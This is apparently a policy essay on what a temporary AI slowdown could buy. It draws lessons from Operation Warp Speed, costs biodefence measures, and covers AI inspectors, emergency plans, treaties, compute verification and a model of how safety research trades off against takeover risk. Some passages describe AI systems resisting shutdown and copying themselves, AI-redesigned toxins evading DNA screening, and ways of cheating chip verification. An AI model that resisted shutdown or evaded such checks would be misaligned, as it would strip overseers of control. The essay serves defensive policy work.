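Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines that used three technologies, two of each, so that one failure would not end the programme. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues illustrate the value of variety in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, using estimates for 20 candidates. The four most promising each had a 28.8% chance of success. If they had succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would have been 74.3%. But three of them used an inactivated form of the virus, and all three would have failed if that technology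 did not work against COVID-19. Allowing for shared risks lowers the figure to 63.1%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions that cells use to make a viral protein, raises it to 65.8%, although the mRNA vaccine's own chance was only 21.6%. Backing all 20 candidates would have raised the chance of at least one success to 87.3%.

Companies also overlapped steps that they would normally take in order. In GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), one company said that it might ordinarily spend six months reviewing its mid-stage trial before starting the final one, but this time took three weeks. Every company that began a final-stage trial did so before its first-stage trial had finished. At least half had not completed certain animal studies before they tested their vaccines on people. They relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type, or ran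 the animal studies alongside the human trials. But all six still collected safety and immune data from a small group before they gave the vaccine to thousands.

Simunaci reports in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* that the government paid to produce five of the six vaccines during the trials. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been worthless, but producing them early put public money at risk, not patients. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States $26 billion a day. At that rate, ending it one day sooner would have covered the programme's official budget of $18 billion.

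Advance orders removed much of the companies' risk. Moderna received up to $483 million for early development, another $472 million for later trials, and up to $1.5 billion to make and deliver 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own development and accepted only an advance order, worth $1.95 billion. Its vaccine was the first to be authorised, which suggests a guaranteed buyer can be enough for a large company that already has money and laboratories.

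A single command under an army general, Gustave Perna, handled logistics. In his Senate testimony, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, Perna (2021) described how his staff used disease forecasts to help choose trial sites, secured more than a billion needles and syringes, and rehearsed distribution with the states every week. They used emergency powers to give vaccine makers priority on 18 supply contracts. Deliveries of both the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began within 24 hours of authorisation.

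### The missed delivery targets

Production fell well behind the forecasts. When the government announced the programme, the programme's chief scientist, Moncef Slaoui, predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020. The actual number was about 20 million, and BioCentury judged his forecast too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply by the end of March.

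Perna's testimony gives easier targets of tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and enough for 300 million Americans by mid-2021. By that standard, the programme was roughly on schedule. Two of the officials involved estimated that it spent $26 billion to $30 billion, well above the official budget.

Shortages of factory capacity, supplies and skilled staff held production back, not money. Other products already occupied most vaccine factories, and few plants had spare capacity to fill and seal vials. One manufacturer told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week before the pandemic. The programme also asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control at two plants because skilled staff were scarce.

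Even so, the programme was well worth the money. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that its vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospital admissions in the United States in their first ten months.

### What nobody could shorten

Scientists could design a vaccine in two days because others had spent years on the groundwork. COVID-19 vaccines train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Before the pandemic, researchers at the National Institutes of Health had found two small changes that hold the spike protein of related coronaviruses in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* explains that a protein fixed in this shape may lead the immune system to make better antibodies.

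The mRNA technology was not new either. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, found that Moderna and BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, had both worked on it for years against other diseases. A Japanese company with less experience did not produce a vaccine quickly.

Similarly, during the Second World War, an American commission developed a flu vaccine in under two years by building on research from the 1930s, while crash programmes for anthrax and other less well understood germs failed.

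The trials also had to wait for people to catch the disease. Moderna planned its first analysis for when 53 of its 30,000 volunteers had fallen ill. The autumn surge in infections brought the analysis forward, according to Langreth's *Moderna shares soar as markets bet its COVID vaccine trial is on* (2020). NIAID's *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reported 95 cases by the time of the analysis, 90 of them in the placebo group.

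Suppose that 15,000 people receive a placebo and one in a thousand falls ill each month. That gives 15 cases a month, so reaching 53 cases would take about three and a half months. If infections tripled, it would take about five weeks. Public health measures can therefore delay a vaccine trial by reducing infections.

More volunteers could have shortened Moderna's trial only to a limited extent. Participants received the two doses 28 days apart, and the regulator then relied on a median of two months of safety data. These two periods add up to about three months, and the first result arrived after less than four. An antibody treatment from the company Regeneron took about as long. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* dates the start of its final-stage trial to early June 2020 and its authorisation to November.

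### What it would take to repeat

Alex Azar, the US health secretary in 2020, worries that people think Operation Warp Speed is easy to repeat. In the Statecraft interview *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*, he said the programme was about execution, not discovery. Most people's immune systems can defeat COVID-19, which was good evidence that a vaccine was possible (there is no such evidence for HIV). He would support a similar programme for Alzheimer's disease only once scientists knew what causes it and how to treat it.

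Robertson and Wu (2023), in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, reach a similar conclusion for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation. They argue that most of the people whose help the programme needs must agree on an urgent and specific goal, and that the basic research must already exist. Engineers often rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9, and Robertson and Wu want at least a 5, meaning that it has worked in a laboratory as part of a larger system. Just before the pandemic, mRNA vaccines were at about 6 or 7.

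If a problem meets both conditions, they recommend the methods Warp Speed used: leaders with authority across agencies, close coordination with companies, use of existing factories and staff, guaranteed purchases, and several routes to the same goal.

D'Souza and colleagues add that a technology can also be too mature for such a programme. If a product is nearly ready for sale, the government needs to get people to adopt it, as with the Y2K repairs, which they class as an infrastructure mission. Stockpiling masks and screening DNA orders are similar tasks. New ways of cleaning indoor air and vaccines for unknown viruses still need the kind of development and testing that Warp Speed paid for.

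Azar is pessimistic about finding the money without a crisis. In about 2005 he could not get $7.1 billion for pandemic flu through Congress, even with help from its leaders. In 2020, after Congress had approved about $2 trillion in relief, he could tell his team not to worry about cost. He also relied on his friendship with the defence secretary, Mark Esper, who offered him the whole department's help in a weekend phone call. A future health secretary may not be close to the defence secretary.

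### Five defences against a biological attack

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs to order DNA. Many suppliers voluntarily check who their customers are and whether an order matches a dangerous organism, but as of mid-2026 American law did not require these checks. Fist and colleagues want Congress to pass a bill that would require them. An executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise the federal framework for DNA screening, and more than a year later Fist and colleagues were still asking for the revision.

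Software to screen DNA orders already exists. The slow steps are passing a law and getting every supplier to obey it, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Attackers could also split an order between companies, or buy a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory. The software needs regular updates too. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening programs often missed them. A fix then caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Screening would probably cost the government less than any of the other defences, because suppliers would pay for most of it.

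The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already collects samples from sewage and arriving travellers, but most tests look for known germs. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. Fist and colleagues propose spending $80 million a year to add it to the existing networks. Two years of this sequencing would cost less than 1% of Warp Speed's official budget.

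Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected 20 days sooner is one thirty-second of the size. Laboratories can buy sequencing machines fairly quickly, but analysts need longer to learn what sewage normally contains, which they must know to recognise something strange without raising constant false alarms.

**Stockpiled masks.** A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the air the wearer breathes. Early in 2020 the American stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators that officials thought the country would need in a year during a severe pandemic. Making respirators requires no new science, and they work against an airborne germ whatever its genetic sequence, so an attacker would find it hard to design a germ that gets past them.

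Factory output limits how quickly the government could stockpile respirators. If it bought one reusable respirator for each of 50 million essential workers at $30 apiece, the order would cost $1.5 billion. Factories would have to make about 4.2 million a month to finish in one year, or 2.1 million a month to finish in two. Ordering before a pandemic would avoid the kind of worldwide competition for supplies that slowed vaccine makers in 2020.

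Better filters and ventilation for cleaning indoor air are available now. Two newer methods are far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills airborne microbes but barely penetrates the skin and eyes, and low concentrations of glycol vapour. Both work in laboratory tests, but few large trials have measured whether people in treated buildings fall ill less often. Fist and colleagues want the government to fund such trials and use the results to update the engineering standard for controlling airborne infection.

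These trials have the same bottleneck as the vaccine trials, since researchers must wait for people to get sick. Most respiratory infections spread in winter, so each year of a slowdown would include one good season for a trial. Installation would take much longer. The United States has almost six million commercial buildings, and equipping them at an assumed $5,000 each would cost about $30 billion.

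A vaccine platform is a method, such as mRNA, that developers can adapt to a new germ by changing one component. Researchers can prepare by making a vaccine against one representative of each of the roughly 25 virus families that infect people. Earlier work on yellow fever and dengue helped them quickly develop vaccine candidates for Zika, a related virus. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* puts the cost of developing a vaccine at up to $500 million, so one for each family would cost at most about $12.5 billion in total. The actual total should be lower, because development of most of these vaccines could stop after early human trials.

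The United States has been cutting back on mRNA vaccine development. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 projects worth almost $500 million. Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, warn that increased scrutiny of such funding could threaten decades of progress.

A pandemic response also needs production capacity. Fist and colleagues recommend paying for "warm-base" manufacturing, which means factories that stay in use and can switch to an emergency product. Azar thinks an idle plant soon loses its skills, so a standby factory would need ordinary work between emergencies, such as making seasonal vaccines.

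The following estimates for the five defences are rough, and assume that governments provide the money on the first day.

| Defence | Slowest step | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Passing a law and enforcing it | A law in force, and large American suppliers screening every order | Inspectors placing fake orders, checks for split orders, and agreements with other countries |
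| Monitoring | Learning what is normal | Sequencing at the main international airports and in large cities | A national network with tested alarms |
| Masks | Factory output | Reusable respirators for health and emergency workers | Enough for most essential workers |
| Air cleaning | Trials in winter, then installation | First trial results, and better filters in many hospitals | A revised standard, and installation in hospitals and care homes |
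| Vaccine platforms | Human trials and building factories | Designs for most virus families, and early trials for a few | Early trials for perhaps ten families, and a full rehearsal of emergency production |

Neither column includes a finished vaccine for an engineered virus, because developers could not test how well one works until people began catching the disease. If developers matched the pace of 2020, people would depend on masks, clean air and early warning for most of the first year.

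### How much depends on an AI slowdown

Work on all five defences could start now. It doesn't require the chips that AI companies use or a more capable model, and the defences would be useful in a natural pandemic even if nobody ever used AI to make a weapon.

A slowdown would give defenders more time before AI models can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. How much time depends on which models the slowdown covers. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about eight months behind the best American ones. If only American companies slowed down and that gap closed at its usual rate, anyone could download a model as capable as today's best about eight months later, possibly with removable safeguards. A one-year slowdown would therefore give defenders about eight months against dangers that today's best models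 already pose, and longer only against abilities that no model has yet.

The slowdown would also delay AI tools that might help defenders, but this probably matters less for pandemic defence than for repairing software. Designing the vaccine took two days in 2020, so a faster design tool would have saved almost no time. Better AI could help more with a virus that scientists understand poorly, or with spotting unusual genetic sequences in sewage. It would do little to shorten trials or add vial-filling plants.

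The main obstacle to starting now is political. If governments announced a slowdown because of a serious danger, that might create the urgency that Azar thinks Congress needs, but urgency fades. Slaoui left in early 2021, and D'Souza and colleagues write that the operation soon returned to ordinary bureaucratic habits and struggled to coordinate vaccines for new variants. Respirators deteriorate in storage and trained staff find other jobs, so defences built during a two-year slowdown would need a permanent budget.

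Governments would also lose much of the benefit if they waited for a slowdown to begin before ordering anything. If a vaccine factory takes 18 months to build, they would have to order it six months before a one-year slowdown began to have it ready by the last day.

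## Laws, outside inspectors and verification

A government that wanted to enforce a slowdown would need people who can see what AI companies are doing, a way to measure how capable their models are, and emergency plans. If other countries joined, each would want proof that the others were keeping the agreement. Most of the institutions that would do this work are very new or don't exist yet.

### What governments do in days and in years

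Governments act fastest when an official already has the necessary power. In April 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the biggest American banks to an emergency meeting about Claude Mythos Preview, according to PYMNTS's *Bessent, Powell Summon Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to block every foreign national from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the risk managers' association GARP. Anthropic withdrew both models, and the government let them return on 1 July.

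Creating new duties takes much longer. The European Commission proposed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in April 2021. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as lifts, to August 2028. A major reason was that the technical standards companies would have to follow weren't ready.

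| Action | Time |
|---|---|
| US cybersecurity agency orders federal agencies to deal with the Log4j flaw | 8 days after someone published an attack |
| Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models, then lifts the restriction | 19 days |
| US officials revise the rules for screening DNA orders | Due in 90 days, unfinished after more than a year |
| Countries agree to limit chemicals that destroy ozone | 28 months from the discovery of the ozone hole to signing |
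| EU duties for high-risk AI | More than six and a half years from proposal to application |

The quick actions were mostly orders for a few organisations to stop or fix something, and none created a body that could run a slowdown for a year. A legislature could prepare for a slowdown by passing a law that funds inspectors immediately and lets an agency order the slowdown later, under stated conditions.

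### Inspectors inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. A dangerous model could also do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Apollo, which tests AI models, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees and hopes to do this work itself.

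METR had tried a more limited version early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic went further and let six METR employees into the company. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes the terms in detail. The arrangement works roughly like this:

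1. The company and the evaluator sign a contract that lists what the company may withhold. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models.
2. The evaluator separates the team from its other staff, because it may also inspect competitors.
3. The team gets company computers, desks and about the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors.
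4. Team members watch models during training, talk to employees, and check whether safeguards work and whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.
5. They write up what they find, including any incidents. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can demand cuts in agreed categories and decides what falls into them.
6. The evaluator publishes its conclusions and can say how much access it really had.

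Amodei's model for this is banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks.

Outside reviewers have already learned more by getting access to confidential information. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, before the new terms applied, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. After seeing Anthropic's confidential examples, it also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version of the report suggested.

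Anthropic still controls a lot of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it. The terms of that study let Anthropic remove anything that was not already public, a broader right than it has under the October arrangement.

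Funding independent evaluators is another problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate its models. Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money in the long run, but neither exists. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

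Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. An inspector invited by the company is in a weaker position than one required by law. Amodei's proposed legislation would partly address this weakness. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the testers it requires could block a model's training as well as its release.

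Finding enough inspectors may be harder than writing the law. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, while Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability research to safety. If five frontier companies each had three teams of six inspectors, they would need 90 people who understand how a frontier model is trained and how tests of it go wrong. Many of the best candidates already work for AI companies, as do many of the best candidates for auditing safety research.

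A year is probably enough to put one small team of outside inspectors in each American frontier company, especially if companies release experienced staff who sell their shares. Building several competing teams at each company would probably take two years. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

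### Measuring capability and reporting incidents

A law that makes companies slow down at a certain level of capability needs a reliable way to measure capability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation. It found that the proposal gave much more detail on overriding state laws than on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else would depend on, most of which did not yet exist.

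A law that required a company to slow down once its AI progress had doubled in speed would be difficult to enforce, because that speed is hard to measure. METR estimated from one set of benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and says that other reasonable ways of analysing the data produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The company and the regulator could therefore each find an analysis to support their position on whether progress had doubled in speed.

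A similar disagreement has already occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under a binding law, that question would have gone to court. Regulators could avoid some of these disputes by choosing the tests, and how to analyze the results, before anyone knows what the results are.

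In the United States, this would mainly be a job for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Fist and colleagues want it to have at least 184 staff and $84 million a year, direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official, and its own staff inside AI companies. Congress could approve the money within weeks, but CAISI would have to compete for experts with companies that pay far more.

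Incident reporting is simpler, and a government office could start receiving reports within months of a law requiring them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models that only their own staff use. Lawmakers should include near misses, because a rule that covered only serious harm would not have required OpenAI to report the warning signs it overlooked before the Hugging Face attack.

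### Plans for an emergency

Gruetzemacher divides emergencies in which people lose control of AI into two kinds, which need different plans. In an accidental emergency, such as many trading agents draining a market faster than people can react, automatic shut-offs can end the problem by disconnecting the systems from each other. In an adversarial emergency, an AI system resists and adapts, so officials would need measures they can escalate, from isolating one network to shutting down data centres or, in the worst case, the power supply.

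They would also have to find and remove every copy of the system before restoring service, or it could start again. Someone needs legal authority to order such a shutdown, and hospitals, food suppliers and power companies need plans for getting through it. Leaders may hesitate too long if they expect a shutdown to kill people on life support.

A government could write a first plan in a few months and rehearse parts of it within a year. It could use the second year to fix problems the rehearsals reveal, such as hospitals without enough backup power. Even emergency meetings need preparation. After the April meeting with the banks, an article published by the Yale Journal on Regulation proposed rules for when to call future emergency meetings, who must attend and what they must do afterwards. It also proposed making a written record at the time.

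### A fast treaty

The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is the usual example of a fast environmental treaty. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985, and 24 countries signed the treaty in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989.

The negotiators could build on earlier work. Scientists had warned since 1974 about a group of chemicals called CFCs, the main cause of the damage. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments had signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer two months before the report on the hole.

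CFCs were also easier to control than AI would be. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. A country that kept using CFCs gained cheaper refrigerators and spray cans, but no power over its rivals. Treaty members could also refuse to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. An AI agreement would be similar only in that few companies make advanced chips or frontier models. There is no safe substitute for a more capable model, and a country that secretly built such a model might gain a military advantage.

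Breaking the ban on CFCs leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no such evidence and could cause harm in much less than five years.

AI negotiators could still copy how the Montreal Protocol developed. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 governments tightened this to a complete phase-out. The United States and China could likewise begin with a modest agreement. Amodei mentions that the White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

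### Checking how chips are used

Verification would rely mainly on tracking compute, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips that are hard to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe how this could work in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They designed their draft treaty for a halt that might last decades, so its limits are stricter than a two-year slowdown would need, but the checks would be similar.

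The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take two to four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only a week or two to reach 10²². The chip limit would therefore make it hard to break the ban in secret, but people could still easily hide smaller runs that need approval.

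Governments would find the chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. Inspectors can then use several methods to check what the chips are doing. The times below are rough estimates.

| Method | What it can show | How someone could cheat | Time until usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records and chip sales | Who has the chips and what they report running | False records, undeclared sites | Months |
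| Visits and power meters | How many chips are there, and perhaps whether they are training a model | Making training look like ordinary use | Months at home, a year or more abroad |
| Rerunning samples of the work | Whether declared work matches the records | Leaving work out of the records | One to two years |
| Chips that report their own use | What kind of program ran, without revealing its details | Tampering with the chip | Two years for a good prototype, longer to replace existing chips |

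Power meters are becoming less useful for telling training from ordinary use, because during reinforcement learning a model produces huge numbers of answers, much as it does for customers. This would matter particularly for the customer-only pause.

Inspectors can check a training run by rerunning samples of it. The company saves its model's state at regular intervals during training, and an inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the calculations on trusted machines and compares the results with the company's. If a company cheated in 10 out of 1,000 intervals and inspectors checked 100, they would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one of the 10. The inspectors would need access to valuable secrets, or a machine that both sides trust to do the comparison.

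Current AI chips can prove some things about the code they run, but Fist and colleagues consider no verification technology mature. By optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. Fist and colleagues propose an American consortium of companies, government and charities that would lend researchers hardware, since a good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. It would also run contests in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. It would then build a pilot data centre that combines all the verification methods.

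This is a good candidate for a crash programme because the aim is fairly clear, teams can try different methods at once, and a contest gives quick results. Twelve months might produce tested prototypes, and 24 months a working pilot. Replacing the world's chips would take years longer, and each new data centre gives inspectors more to monitor.

Without better technology, inspectors could more easily confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted work. Fist and colleagues warn that "pacing" might then become a euphemism for a pause. An early agreement would need intrusive visits or a cruder limit, or it would carry a greater risk of cheating.

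### Social reform and the danger of crisis law

Some people who want AI development stopped would spend the time mainly on social reform. They want the public, rather than competition between companies, to decide how fast AI develops and what it is for. They also propose new rights, such as the right to appeal a machine's important decisions to a person. Critics reply that stopping AI without a plan would be bad policy when so many people already use it and investors have spent so much on it.

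Legislatures could grant most of these rights without a slowdown, but public deliberation takes time that rapid AI development may not allow. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens began considering abortion in November 2016, and voters changed the constitution 18 months later. A similar process for AI could fit into a two-year slowdown, though it might take longer because Ireland had already argued about abortion for decades and most people know much less about AI.

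A government in a hurry can also pass bad laws. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the US government has less and less time between surprises and could easily make things worse. The June export order shows how blunt emergency powers can be. It locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, which could stop safety researchers from studying the models that worried the government. Lawfare, a legal publication, concluded in October 2026 that the government's actions that summer amounted to a licensing system in practice, although the president had disclaimed one in his own order.

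Emergency powers can last long after the emergency. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials later used one section to secretly collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A court ruled in 2015 that the law had never allowed this. Congress repeatedly extended that section past its original expiry date.

Fist and colleagues want any new rules to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid creating a regulator that a few companies could use to concentrate power. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the federal rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

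A slowdown law could also require officials to publish the reasons for their orders, let companies challenge those orders quickly in court, and expire unless the legislature votes to renew it. But a company that knows the expiry date can stockpile chips and training data and wait for the law to end.

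## How long the safety work takes and how much time rivals allow

A slowdown can last only as long as the leader can hold back without being overtaken, and it helps only if safety research makes enough progress in that time. The economist Li Gan (2026) combined these two limits in a mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The result depends mainly on how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger. Nobody has measured this, so the model can show how productive safety research would have to be for a slowdown to work, but it can't predict whether one would.

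### Gan's model

The model covers the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

The hazard is the chance per month, at a given time, that people irreversibly lose control of AI if they have not already lost it. The probability of losing control over a period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. At 2.82 a month, the chance of keeping control for a month would be about 6%.

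Some of the risk comes from operating a dangerous model, and it grows every month the model runs. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. A slowdown therefore adds months of exposure to existing models, and is worthwhile only if safety research makes up for the added risk.

In the model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies every hazard by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves each hazard. In the basic version, knowledge gained from today's AI systems protects later ones just as well.

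At full speed, a company uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months.

A regulator then promises that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The delay is limited to 12 months because a rival could overtake the company after that. Under these limits, the company has 30 months in all.

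### The shortest possible time

Let h be the hazard of simply operating the final model if nobody had done any safety research, and c the ceiling. Safety knowledge has to bring h down to c, so h × e^(−S) can be at most c. This means that S must be at least ln(h/c), where ln is the natural logarithm. If knowledge grows by at most a × σ × y each month, the work takes at least this many months:

T ≥ ln(h/c) / (a × σ × y)

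| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| T | Months from AI that fully automates coding to the final model | At most 30 |
| h | Monthly hazard of operating the final model without any safety knowledge | 2.82 |
| c | Ceiling on the monthly hazard | 0.0492 |
| σ | Knowledge gained per month with 5% of compute on safety | 0.086 |
| a | Safety productivity, as a multiple of what Gan assumes | 1 |
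| y | How many times faster knowledge grows with all compute on safety | 2.74 |

The hazard has to fall about 57-fold, which is 5.8 halvings. When safety research gets the usual 5% of compute, it removes 8.3% of the hazard a month, so each halving takes about eight months. With all compute on safety, a halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months.

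Moving from 5% to 100% of compute is a twentyfold increase, but Gan estimates that it speeds up learning only 2.74 times. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company learns by studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of compute. This gives a speedup of 0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74.

If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the minimum time it takes doubles to 34.4 months and the regulator cannot keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity. Below that, pausing, slowing down or doing the research in a different order does not help.

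Above 57%, success is possible but not certain, because the calculation allocates all the compute for the whole period to safety research, which would leave none for developing the final model.

### Learning first, then resuming

Gan therefore tests a plan that a company could carry out. The company stops improving its models for 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late.

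The plan takes advantage of the company's compute quadrupling in a year. The company can then match its original pace of capability research with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research, leaving no compute for customers until month 30.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor shown that none exists.

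At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. At the assumed productivity, it leaves 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. Most of the benefit comes from the amount of safety research done, including after development resumes. If the company went back to spending 5% on safety after the first year, the risk would be 9% even at the assumed productivity, and the hazard would exceed the ceiling.

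The ceiling alone would allow much more risk than these figures suggest. It allows a 4.8% chance of catastrophe a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Staying at the ceiling for 30 months would bring the total risk to 77%. The plan's total risk is lower because its monthly risk stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

### If the inputs are wrong

The main inputs are the 18 months at full speed, the 75% risk, the reduction to around 40% under a cap on risk, and the year of lead. All four are judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

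Even the figure for safety productivity comes from these judgments. Gan treats the cap on risk as a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research, then calculates that knowledge must grow by 8.3% a month for such a pause to reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The model is therefore not independent evidence that a year of safety research would help that much, because Gan assumes this from the start.

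Putting other values into the formula shows which assumptions are most important:

| Scenario | Minimum time | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's assumptions | 17.2 months | 30 months |
| Safety research is half as productive | 34.4 months | 30 months |
| A year's pause cuts the risk to 60%, not 40% | 31.5 months | 30 months |
| Extra compute does not speed up safety research at all | 47 months | 30 months |
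| The risk at full speed is 25%, with the same ceiling | 10.5 months | 30 months |
| The ceiling is ten times stricter | 27 months | 30 months |
| Development at full speed takes 36 months, with a slightly stricter ceiling | 24.1 months | 48 months |

How much extra compute helps safety research has one of the largest effects on the estimate, and companies could study this now. If the research is limited by researchers' time or by serial work, moving chips to it will achieve much less than Gan assumes. If the part of the research that uses compute grew in proportion to compute rather than to its square root, the minimum would fall to under five months.

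The 75% risk at full speed is also far above many other estimates. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. A lower risk makes the same ceiling easier to meet, but people who think the danger is low would probably also want a stricter ceiling. If the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk, the minimum time does not change.

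A ceiling can also be too strict for any plan to meet. If the ceiling were more than about 20 times stricter, the first model in the scenario would exceed it on the first day, before anyone could learn anything.

Another assumption is that safety knowledge stays useful as models grow more capable. If half of it became useless, the plan of learning first would need safety research to be 7% more productive than assumed. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise a more severe version of this problem.

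Stronger models could instead make safety research easier, as Amodei argues they already have. If it became three times as productive by the end of the period, success might be possible with only 22% of the assumed productivity at the start. The plan of learning first would still need 64%, because it does so much of its research on the weakest model. (Gan finds that a later pause can sometimes be better, as does a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)

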